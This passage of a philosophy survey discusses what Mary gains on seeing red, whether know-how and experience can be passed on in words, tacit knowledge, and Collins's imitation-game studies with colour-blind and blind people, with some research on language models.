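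Stoljar prefers to say that Mary knows *p* in her room and to separate ability from know-how. A pianist who has lost her arms knows how to play but cannot, and Mary in her room might know how to imagine red but be unable to do it until she sees red. To explain why gaining this ability counts as gaining knowledge, Stoljar points to an ambiguity in the phrase "what it is like to see red". Someone who wonders what it is like to see red wants the answer to a question, but someone who loves what it is like to see red loves a kind of experience. "Mary knows what it is like to see red" can be read either way, and on the second reading her abilities amount to knowing a kind of experience. This defends Lewis's view, but it is odd to say that Mary knew how to imagine red all along, and the defence relies on knowledge of things, which was supposed to be the rival theory.

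Schwarz's reading of Lewis suggests a simpler defence. By "information" Lewis meant whatever rules out possible worlds. He accepted that Mary gains indexical knowledge, which people express with words such as "I", "now" and "this", and he thought it plausible that she gains new concepts too. He could therefore agree that she learns *p*, provided *p* does not distinguish between worlds that are physically alike. It might not, since Mary may have had no way to imagine red until she saw it, in which case *p* became true only when she left the room. Jackson agreed that new facts about Mary are compatible with physicalism.

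Intellectualism therefore blocks Lewis's quick argument that Mary learns no fact because she gains only know-how, but it doesn't show that she learns a non-physical fact. It also doesn't imply that a better lecture would have helped her. On Stanley's view, there are ways of thinking that no description can supply, and a practical way of thinking about imagining red could be one of them.

### Acquaintance with red

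In 1994 Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance rather than facts or abilities, and he counted acquaintance as a third kind of knowledge. Being acquainted with something means being familiar with it in the most direct way possible, which for a colour quality means experiencing it. A physicalist can add that the quality is a physical property of experiences. On this view, Mary knew all about that property in her room, including which experiences had it, but she had not yet experienced it herself.

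Pitt defends a similar view in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*. Someone who tastes sea urchin knows what it tastes like, even if she has no idea what she is eating and forms no thought about it. This view fits Marianna among the coloured chairs well, and also the shopper, who knows the exact shade for as long as she looks at it. Pitt allows that people can keep this knowledge by remembering the experience.

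Brie Gertler objects that physicalists cannot explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know its quality. If the quality is physical, one might expect a scientist to know it best by examining it. A physicalist might answer that seeing red puts the property in Mary's own brain, whereas reading about it gives her only a description. But much happens in people's bodies without their being aware of it, so the property's presence in her brain can't be the whole explanation.

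Jackson's defenders can also accept that Mary gains acquaintance and add that it enables her to learn a truth: that other people's experiences of tomatoes have *that* quality. Conee thinks she already knew this, because she knew under what conditions normal observers have experiences with the quality. If he is right, we still need to explain why it seems new to her.

### An old fact under a new concept

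Many physicalists answer that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. Suppose that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realizes "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, although he was not missing any fact about anyone's location. Similarly, Mary already knew that people looking at tomatoes have a certain physical kind of experience. Now that she has seen red, she knows the same fact by thinking that they have *that* kind of experience.

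On this view, her new thought contains a phenomenal concept, a concept of an experience that one gets only by having the experience. In Brian Loar's influential 1990 version, it is a concept for recognising a kind of experience when it recurs. Pitt compares such concepts to those of people with perfect pitch, who immediately recognise a note as middle C. Loar also argues against the view that Mary gains only know-how. People can reason with what they learn from experience, as in "If pains feel like *this*, then I should see a dentist," whereas an ability cannot be the "if" part of a sentence.

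Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, because she thinks of Venus through two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. A common objection is that if Mary likewise thinks of one physical quality in two ways, it seems that she must do so through two properties, and the one she meets on seeing red might not be physical. Loar replied that a phenomenal concept refers to an experience directly, not through a further property, because the experience itself triggers the concept. His critics answer that being triggered by red does not capture how vividly the look of red is present to Mary when she thinks of it.

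David Papineau and Katalin Balog tried to supply what was missing by comparing phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. Just as a sentence about the word "cat" contains that word, a thought about the look of red might contain a sample of that look. Papineau has since dropped the proposal. Pitt thinks it is impossible, because a thought can no more contain a colour than it can contain the sound of a trumpet. His argument depends on his theory, which many philosophers reject, that thinking has a distinctive feel unlike that of any of the senses.

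Derek Ball and Tye both argued in 2009 that phenomenal concepts don't exist. They relied on an example from Tyler Burge in which a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He must have been using the same concept as the doctor without fully understanding it, or she would have had nothing to correct. Ball and Tye argued that Mary can likewise get the concept of seeing red by talking to her colleagues and deferring to them. Alter replies that she has the concept in her room but masters it only when she sees red. Grzankowski and Tye doubt that anyone can partially possess a concept. They also object that mastering a thought she already knew to be true would give Mary no new knowledge.

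### An answer based on acquaintance

Grzankowski and Tye's own account combines acquaintance with propositional knowledge. They hold that knowing what it is like to see red requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like to see red?" But they also hold that Mary could think every such answer before she had seen any colour, so they conclude that she lacks the right basis for her answer.

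In Grzankowski and Tye's version, Mary wears contact lenses that make everything look black and white until they dissolve on her thirtieth birthday. She sees red while a scanner records her brain, and she thinks, "This experience is amazing." Then someone gives her new lenses and erases her memory of the day. Later she watches a video of herself seeing red for the first time and saying that the experience is amazing, but she mistakes the person on the screen for a friend. She points at the screen and repeats the words. She is thinking the same thing about the same experience as before, but she no longer knows what it is like. Grzankowski and Tye explain that she once based the belief on her own acquaintance with red and now bases it on testimony. Acquaintance must last in some form after the experience ends, because people know what pineapple tastes like even when they aren't eating it.

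This account is probably the best explanation of why Mary's colleagues could tell her so much and still not tell her what she wanted to know. But it has an awkward consequence. If a juror believes on a witness's word that Mark murdered Tina and then sees a film of the murder, she has a better reason for her belief, but we would not usually say that she has now learned who did it. Grzankowski and Tye can reply that "knowing what it is like" is unusual because, in a case like Mary's, the phrase requires a particular kind of reason. They accept that it requires less elsewhere. For example, if a nervous volunteer asks what seeing red will be like, Mary can tell him that it is a lot like seeing orange, even though she has seen neither.

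Mary may not need to know the answer to a question in order to know what it is like to see red. Grzankowski and Tye rely on the standard treatment of sentences with "knows what" or "knows who", on which the person knows a proposition. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* responds with the sentence "My dog knows who I am thinking of". If the speaker is thinking of their partner, the sentence is true as long as the dog knows the partner, even if the dog knows no answer to a question. If "Mary knows what it is like to see red" works in the same way, acquaintance alone may be enough, as Conee and Pitt believe. Pitt says that Marianna, or anyone else who looks at red without forming a thought about it, knows what red is like, while Grzankowski and Tye say that she does not yet know.

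| What Mary gains | Is it propositional knowledge? | Could more description have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dennett) | There is no new knowledge | Yes, a complete description already had |
| A non-physical fact (Jackson in 1982) | Yes | No |
| A physical fact that words cannot convey (suggested by Flanagan) | Yes | No |
| Abilities to remember, imagine and recognise (Nemirow, Lewis) | No, unless intellectualism is true | Not from nothing, but perhaps for someone who has seen similar colours |
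| Acquaintance with red (Conee, Pitt) | No | No |
| An old fact under a phenomenal concept (Loar) | Yes, though the fact is not new | No |
| An answer based on acquaintance (Grzankowski and Tye) | Yes | It could supply the answer but not the basis |

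## Can skill and experience be passed on in words?

Nearly every account of what Mary gains implies that more lectures would not have given it to her. Nobody expects to learn swimming from a lecture either. But people learn to make soup or change a light bulb by reading instructions, and they read memoirs to find out what it is like to go to war. Words can clearly pass on some skills, and perhaps something of some experiences, so the question is what they can't pass on and why.

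### Being told how

Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, starts with an easy case. Sally, a tourist, wants to see the house of her favourite composer and asks a local, Mark, how to find it. He tells her it is the red house on Bond Street. If Sally can find Bond Street, believing Mark is enough for her to know how to find the house.

Ted Poston, who drew the contrast between learning about Turin and learning to swim, doubts that telling people things gives them new know-how. In his example, a friend tells John, an expert fisherman, how to tie a knot called the Bimini twist, and John can then tie it. Poston says John learned only how one ought to tie this knot, and could tie it because of his general skill with knots. Peet answers with a man who has never tied a knot and hardly knows what one is. Someone tells him to fold a piece of string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull,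 and he can then tie an overhand knot. He may be relying on an old ability to handle string, but people who learn by practice also build on things they could already do. If that ruled out new know-how, hardly anyone would ever gain any.

These examples suggest that words can generally give someone know-how if they divide the task into steps she can already carry out, as Pavese's short program does for the machine that can add but not multiply. A recipe works for a cook who can chop, simmer and season. A beginner told to fold in the egg whites can't go on until somebody shows her how to fold or describes it in smaller movements.

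It is less clear that such learning counts as testimony. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, points out that people learn a great deal from what others say without simply accepting it as true. A coach who shouts "Elbows up!" has not said anything that could be true. Hawley also questions whether know-how gained from words depends on the speaker being trustworthy, as knowledge from testimony does. Peet argues that it does, using a changed version of the story about Sally. Mark now has no idea where the composer lived and wants to mislead her, but he happens to name the right house. Sally will get there, but Peet argues that she does not know how to find it. This verdict is doubtful if Cath is right that Charlie learned to change a light bulb from instructions that were correct by accident. But Mark's words make Sally able to reach the house in both versions, so the dispute is about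 whether to call her ability knowledge.

Riding a bicycle is much harder to pass on. In Poston's example, Bill knows how to ride and tells Hannah how. She understands and believes him, but she still doesn't know how to ride. Kotzee (2016), in *Learning How*, discusses a similar example from Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard. David tells Roger step by step how to play a difficult guitar riff, and Roger memorises the instructions but still doesn't know how to play it. Poston, Carter and Pritchard use these cases to argue against intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing facts, because facts usually pass from speaker to hearer.

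Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, replies that Bill does not have the knowledge that Hannah needs. In the terms of Stanley's distinction, she needs to know how she could ride in her present physical state, not after training. Until she has trained, there is no such way, so Bill has no knowledge of one to pass on. Cath contrasts this with a door that opens when someone enters the code 4359 and pulls the handle up. Hannah has opened plenty of doors, so she could already open this one that way, and Bill can tell her how. On this account, practice makes it true that Hannah could ride in her present state, rather than revealing a fact that Bill's words failed to convey.

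This explains the contrast between the door and the bicycle without appealing to any special way of thinking about riding. But Glick's forgetful swimmer is a problem for this explanation too. She learns from a recording how she can swim, but she would still sink.

Peet thinks the trouble is that Hannah does not fully understand what Bill tells her. Instructions for cycling refer to situations that a rider recognises by how her body feels, and someone who has never tried anything similar has no concepts for those feelings. Learners often understand an instruction better after practising. If Hannah did understand Bill completely, Peet says, she would know how to ride even if she could not do it yet, just as a pianist who has lost her hands still knows how to play. The comparison seems weak, since Hannah has no such injury and lacks only practice. If a beginner needs practice to understand the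 instructions, then Peet and Poston agree that words alone will not get her riding, but they disagree about whether this shows anything about the nature of know-how.

*Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) argues that both facts and know-how are sometimes easy to pass on and sometimes hard. Words can direct practice even where they can't replace it. Kotzee describes Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account of how people learn complicated physical activities, in which novices act haltingly and stick rigidly to rules they have been taught, while experts no longer rely on the rules. A swimming manual could therefore help a beginner in the first weeks but be useless to a champion.

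### Being told what it is like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that they teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Her examples include tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, and having a first child. Such an experience is also personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about, as parenthood often does.

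Paul's main concern was how anyone can choose such an experience rationally. On the standard theory, a person should work out the expected value of each option:

expected value = sum, over the possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × its value to her)

Someone deciding whether to have a child has to put a value on being a parent. If that value depends largely on what being a parent is like for her, and she can't know this in advance, she can't work out the value. Paul argues that asking parents whether they are glad they had children doesn't solve the problem, because their answers don't tell her what it will be like for her. If she relies only on their answers, Paul adds, she leaves her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life.

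Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, contrasts Paul's claim with how people try to tell others what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and for the politicians who might send them. Another book collects 148 first-person reports of experiences such as giving birth or being bitten by a shark. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. In one sense she does not know what war is like, but it would be odd to insist that the interviews taught her nothing about it.

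Cath's solution relies on the idea that to know what an experience is like is to know, of some way of feeling, that the experience feels that way. Sherman knows many such truths from testimony, but she doesn't know them in a phenomenal way, which would require her knowledge to rest on her own acquaintance with the feeling. In most conversations, people say that someone knows what war is like only if she knows such truths in this way. Grzankowski and Tye give a similar account of Mary, who could have had the answer in her room but not the right basis for it.

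Cath also argues that testimony can give partial knowledge of what an experience is like, because the hearer may have had similar experiences. Most readers of Marlantes have been frightened, exhausted or bereaved, and can draw on those experiences. Conee's example of Martha, who can visualise cherry red after hearing that it lies between burgundy and fire red, shows how this might work for a colour. But someone who has never smelled anything like a skunk would learn very little from a description of the smell.

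Partial knowledge weakens Paul's argument about choice, since a rough idea of parenthood may be enough for a rough estimate of its value, and people make most decisions with rough estimates anyway. But a hearer usually has to take the speaker's word for how closely her own experience resembles the one described. A reader who has been in a car crash may think she now understands combat fairly well, and she has no way of checking. Better testimony also doesn't solve the other half of Paul's problem. Even if a woman knew exactly how parenthood would feel, she would have to decide whether to judge it by what she cares about now or by what she would care about afterwards.

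### Words for smells

How much a speaker can convey about an experience also depends on the words their language has. English has many words for colours but few for smells, apart from those that name a source, such as "lemony". Jahai, spoken by hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. One covers the musty smell of old dwellings, mushrooms and stale food.

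In *Odors are expressible in language, as long as you speak the right language* (2014), Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult asked ten speakers of Jahai and ten of English to name 12 odours and 80 colours. The English speakers named the colours easily but struggled with the odours. Their descriptions of odours were long, seldom matched one another, and mostly guessed at the source of the smell. One man struggled to describe cinnamon and settled on a brand of chewing gum. The Jahai speakers named odours about as easily as colours, and used abstract words for both.

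The groups were small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that smells are inherently indescribable. Some of the difficulty English speakers have in describing smells comes from their language, or from how little they talk about smells. However, a richer vocabulary mainly helps people who already know the smells. Someone who had never smelled anything musty could learn from a Jahai speaker that mushrooms and old dwellings smell alike, but would still not know what that smell is like.

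### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how they recognise it.

Polanyi had already discussed cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He gave the rule that a cyclist unknowingly follows when she steers into a fall: for a given angle of lean, the curvature of her path is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. In modern notation,

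1/r = g tan θ / v²

where r is the radius of the curve, g the acceleration due to gravity, θ the angle of lean and v the speed. At 18 kilometres an hour, a cyclist leaning five degrees has to ride a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 117 metres. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off, because she couldn't measure the angle and do the sum in time. So a cyclist's knowledge is tacit in the sense that she can't state it, even though, as with the ball players' eye movements, a scientist can.

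The word "tacit" also has a weaker sense, for knowledge that people haven't written down. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, simulated companies in which language models played employees who each knew some facts about a table of data. A program that questioned the employees recovered all the facts in 94.9 per cent of 864 runs. These facts were tacit only in the weaker sense, because any employee who knew one could state it in a sentence.

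The sociologist Harry Collins separated these senses in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but have not, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that others need it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. Collins remarks that people could balance a bicycle by following written rules if it fell over slowly enough, for example in the very weak gravity of an asteroid. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and individuals get it by taking part in the group's life. Riding in traffic is an example, since a cyclist has to know what drivers expect of one another, which varies by place and over time. Collins thinks that only collective knowledge is tacit in a strong sense, because nobody knows how to write it down or build it into a machine.

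The first case Collins studied turned out to be relational. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalls looking for a master's topic around 1970 and meeting scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The journals contained very good information about how to build one, but everyone who worked only from the articles ended up with something that looked like a laser and produced no beam. The people who succeeded had all spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

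Lasers built from a circuit diagram failed because one wire was too long. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and people working from the diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The long wire from there to the upper electrode had too much inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy it without knowing why it mattered. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, and nobody had realised that the articles should mention the length.

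One sentence about the length of a wire would have saved the laser's builders a lot of trouble. The case alone is therefore weak support for Collins's view that science is more like learning a language or culture than passing on separate pieces of information. It does show that written instructions can be incomplete in ways that neither the writer nor the reader can see, since a reader who doesn't know that the wire's length matters won't ask about it. Collins later came to think that someone can become fluent in the talk of a practice without doing it, through long conversation with practitioners. He calls this fluency interactional expertise.

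### How much is merely unsaid?

Relational knowledge is hard for an outsider to tell from the other kinds until somebody states it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to get a language model to state what expert mathematics teachers know. They used written exchanges between tutors and young schoolchildren, each ending with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. They gave 320 of these to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced an eight-step guide, which they compared with a three-step framework that other researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors.

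The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, 456 in the final sample, and had each reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the expert's score on the same mistake. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Novices given the framework from the interviews scored 0.43 below, and those given the eight-step guide scored 0.09 above. The difference between the two kinds of guidance was statistically significant. A guide that GPT-4o had written without seeing any of the exchanges did no better than the framework, so the eight-step guide's advantage came from the record of what experts had done.

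The guide did better than the framework on caring, but the two did not differ significantly in usefulness. The guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 per cent of the novices who read it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts had also mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but the framework lists it as one of many options. Novices who read the framework therefore saw encouragement mentioned but had little sign that it mattered most, like the builders with their circuit diagrams.

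In another test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general advice from two university web pages led to overall scores about as high as the guide did, but lower scores for usefulness. Some of the guide's content was therefore already published. A list of categories from interviews is also probably not the best advice that four good teachers could write for a beginner, so the paper's title overstates its result. Experienced human tutors broadly agreed with the model's scores, with a correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness. The study shows fairly well that some of the experts' tacit knowledge was relational, and that a program could find it in records of their work. Those records were complete, as a record of swimming would not be, because the experts' whole performance consisted of written replies.

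Laboratory work also requires manual skill. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Perhaps the tasks needed somatic knowledge that no text could supply. The novices may instead have failed to ask about something they did not know was important, or the models, which are now well over a year old, may have given poor advice. One way to separate these explanations would be to give another group an expert who could watch them work but help only by talking.

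## How much do people understand of a sense or practice they have never had?

A woman born blind and a journalist who has talked with tennis players for thirty years without ever playing have learned about colour and tennis largely through language. They are the closest human parallel to a machine that learns from descriptions alone, but the parallel is loose. The blind woman has other senses, so she can think of colour as something that a sense she lacks picks up, much as her skin picks up heat. She can also ask why anyone cares whether her shoes match her coat, and her friends correct her when she gets something wrong. A text-only model in pretraining has no senses to compare with the missing one, and it cannot ask questions.

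### Fluency without practice

Harry Collins first used the term "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in a field's language without the ability to practise it, to describe his own position. In the 1990s he started spending long periods among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. Collins (2016) recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that he could talk physics with them over dinner but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He calls the ability to do those things contributory expertise.

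His theory depends on a distinction between a community and its members. There could be no language of tennis if nobody played. But in *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that one person can learn to understand tennis from that language without playing, just as someone who cannot sit down can know what a chair is. They also cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, but spoke fluently because she had spent her life in conversation. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had used her case against Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent.

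Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, says he agreed with Lenat too hastily. Madeleine had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech. Dogs and cats grow up surrounded by human talk and never learn it, so not every listener can learn language from conversation alone. Madeleine also had a sense of up and down, of movement and of other people's company. Collins doubts that anyone has shown these senses to be necessary for learning a language, but he accepts that a computer without them is in a different position from Madeleine.

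The boldest version of the theory, the strong interactional hypothesis, holds that someone who has only talked about a practice can, in principle, become so fluent that no language-only test would distinguish them from a practitioner. Collins and Evans offer it as a conjecture for others to try to refute, but they admit that this is hard. Someone who fails a test may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned from more than words.

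Collins thinks people can learn through conversation to judge a practice as well as its practitioners do, though he says they can't learn to ride a bicycle that way. The ability to judge overlaps with know-how as Ryle described it, since Ryle's expert can both tie a knot and spot a clumsy movement in someone else's attempt. An interactional expert might be able to spot the clumsy movement without being able to tie the knot. This kind of learning also depends on practitioners talking about what they do. Collins suspects that soldiers tell outsiders so little about the worst of the front line that civilians may be unable to acquire this kind of understanding of it.

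### The imitation game

Collins and Evans look for interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. For colour vision it works as follows:

1. A judge with normal colour vision types questions to two hidden people.
2. One of them also has normal colour vision and answers naturally. The other is colour-blind and answers as if he were not.
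3. The judge compares the two answers to each question, typically for six to eight questions, then says which person is pretending and how confident the judgement is.
4. The researchers also run the game in reverse, with a colour-blind judge and a pretender who has normal colour vision.

Colour-blind people have heard colour-seers talk about colour all their lives, while most colour-seers rarely hear colour-blind people discuss what they see. If understanding comes from conversation, colour-blind people should be better at pretending to see colour than colour-seers are at pretending to be colour-blind.

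In games where judges tried to pick out pretenders, colour-blind people were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision, according to the researchers quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Judges with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, could pick out the pretenders who lacked it. Few people have perfect pitch, so the rest of us hear little talk about what it is like. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the 2006 report of these games, concludes that people well socialised in a group's language pass and others do not. The contrast is more persuasive than either result alone because both groups of pretenders lack a perceptual ability, so that lack can't by itself explain why only one group was caught.

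Blind people pretending to see also did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins and Evans had expected this test to reveal the limits of the strong hypothesis, and were surprised when it did not. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) includes an exchange in which a sighted judge asked how accurately a person can tell whether a tennis ball has landed in or out. The blind player answered that players are usually not level with the line, and that even a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one a millimetre away. This is a good answer, and a person could work it out from knowing by touch how small a millimetre is.

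Collins played the game himself, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field wrote seven questions, and Collins and a real physicist answered them by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven could not tell which was his, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, he tried a more elaborate version with eight new questions. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum was 32.

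| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Harry Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins scored well above the astronomers, though they do physics for a living and he does not. Conversation in the right field seems to have helped more here than practice in a neighbouring one. Only the specialists could see the difference, since the social scientists in the last column gave everyone similar marks.

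Collins then marked the answers himself and found that his knowledge was out of date. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. He thought the physicists had got it wrong, because he remembered the main problem as changes in air density caused by wind. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

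### What does passing the game show?

The two games with Collins involved one pretender and a few markers. Seven of nine physicists could not choose, which is decent evidence that Collins was hard to spot but doesn't show that his understanding equalled theirs. The rules also helped him by excluding mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of style. Collins and Evans defend the ban on mathematics by arguing that many physicists don't need it. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* found this hard to believe, and an experimenter in the field told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. If so, the game tested fluency in only part of what physicists say to each other.

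A review in American Scientist (2008) objects to counting normal colour vision as a kind of expertise. This is a fair point about the word, but the experiment needs only a group that has an ability and a group that talks with them. A more damaging worry is that most colour-blind people see many colours, and all of them see the traffic lights and tomatoes that the questions are about.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans who worked on the early games, and Francisco Lima made two larger criticisms in *The value of practice* (2016). The first is that the result depends as much on the judge as on the pretender. To catch a pretender, a judge has to think of a question that the two groups would answer differently, which takes some knowledge of both. Colour-blind people know that others believe colour-blind people read traffic lights by position, so they know what to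 ask. People with normal vision have seldom had to think about it. Collins and Evans agree that the judge matters, but reply that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers, and that the colour-blind judge's insight into colour-seers is itself interactional expertise. Both replies seem right, but some pretenders may still have passed because nobody asked them anything difficult.

Ribeiro and Lima's second criticism is that no one has produced an example of expertise gained purely from talk. Collins had visited all the detectors he wrote about. He and Evans answer that a visitor to such a site sees concrete tunnels, steel tubes and screens he can't interpret, and learns nothing about how the instrument works. They also describe a detector in Tokyo whose unexplained noise many physicists blamed on light scattered inside its long tubes. Collins heard there that one could shake a tube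 without affecting the output, and repeated this to the manager of a rival project, who changed his mind without shaking a tube himself. The manager learned this by testimony, though he had plenty of experience with similar instruments to help him understand it.

Collins and Evans also point to the blind players, who had no chance to watch tennis as adults. But these players had lost their sight in early childhood rather than being born blind, and Collins and Evans concede that the experiment is imperfect.

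Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), an independent group, later ran a different version in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and describe aloud what they would do, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the eighth from age three, though all eight could perceive some light or movement. The 221 judges then judged one description at a time, deciding whether it was genuine.

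The researchers measured how well judges did by a quantity called sensitivity, or d′. In its simplest form,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of genuine descriptions that the judge accepts, F is the share of imitations that the judge wrongly accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A judge who is guessing has a d′ of zero.

Blind judges spotted sighted pretenders with a d′ of 0.94, equivalent to an unbiased judge being right about 68 per cent of the time. Based on the Cardiff results, the researchers had predicted that sighted judges would be unable to spot blind pretenders, but these judges did so with a d′ of 0.67, or about 63 per cent. A difference of that size would easily go unnoticed in a game with a handful of judges. Arsal and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis had also treated answers as independent, although some people had played several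 roles.

Blind people pretending to be sighted did reasonably well. One described looking for the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver who was turning right. Sighted people's imitations of blindness were less detailed. They averaged 184 words, against 338 for the genuine accounts, which explained such things as how to line up with the kerb and listen for the parallel traffic. Even sighted judges who rarely met blind people caught some of these imitations. Sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around did not do statistically significantly better than those judges, despite averaging 13 years in the job.

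A defender of the strong hypothesis can say that people seldom explain how they cross a road by sight, so the blind participants had little to learn from. That may be true, but Collins and Evans warned that this kind of excuse would always be available. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that conversation can take people a long way towards talking like practitioners. Conversation can also convey things that are never written down. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose claims other physicists had stopped believing, published a paper reporting a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. The paper looked respectable, and when he and his colleagues tested it in 2015, it got past the software that screened submissions to a physics archive. Only someone who knew how physicists talked about Weber would have known to ignore it.

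### Colour without sight

The imitation game tests whether a person can sound right. Other research compares what blind and sighted people believe about colour. John Locke described a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that such a man might learn the names of colours and which things have them, but could not get the idea of a colour from words.

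Many blind people know how colours relate to each other. In *Colour envisioned* (2018), Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis gave blind and sighted people the names of pairs of colours and asked how alike the colours were. They used the answers to draw a map for each group, with similar colours close together, and the two maps were much alike. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts summarises such findings as showing that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. The next section covers similar tests of language models.

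Blind people's grasp of why things have their colours may be more surprising. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people (Barratt, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, 2021). The researchers asked what colour an object was, why, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022). Both groups expected two bananas to match, and two stop signs, but not two cars. They gave similar explanations and reasoned in the same way about invented objects that nobody could have described to them. So the blind participants knew something more general than a list of colour facts. They understood that a banana's colour comes from the kind of fruit it is, that a stop sign's colour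 serves a purpose, and that a car's colour is a matter of taste.

The groups differed on the facts themselves. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. This is close to the reverse of what Locke expected, since these facts were supposed to be the easy part to learn from words, and blind participants had learned them less well.

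In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour. Yet when sighted people described animals, they found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned how animals look by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour.

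The pattern of the blind participants' errors suggested another explanation, that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they might infer that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This works well for texture but poorly for colour, because knowing that something is a large mammal doesn't tell you whether it is grey or brown. Sighted people could easily tell them the colour, but have little reason to mention what everyone around them can see. Much of what the blind participants lacked may therefore be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

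Studies of associations between colour and other qualities gave more mixed results. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. People seem to learn the direction of this association from language, but only part of its strength. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people's links between colours and emotions were highly similar to other people's, whether they saw a patch of colour or only its name.

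These studies show that claim (c), that someone can acquire a piece of knowledge from words, holds for many truths about colour. They don't test acquaintance with colour. A blind person who knows that red is like orange is in the same position as Mary when she told a nervous volunteer what seeing red would be like. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra resources for learning from what others say.

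### Molyneux's question

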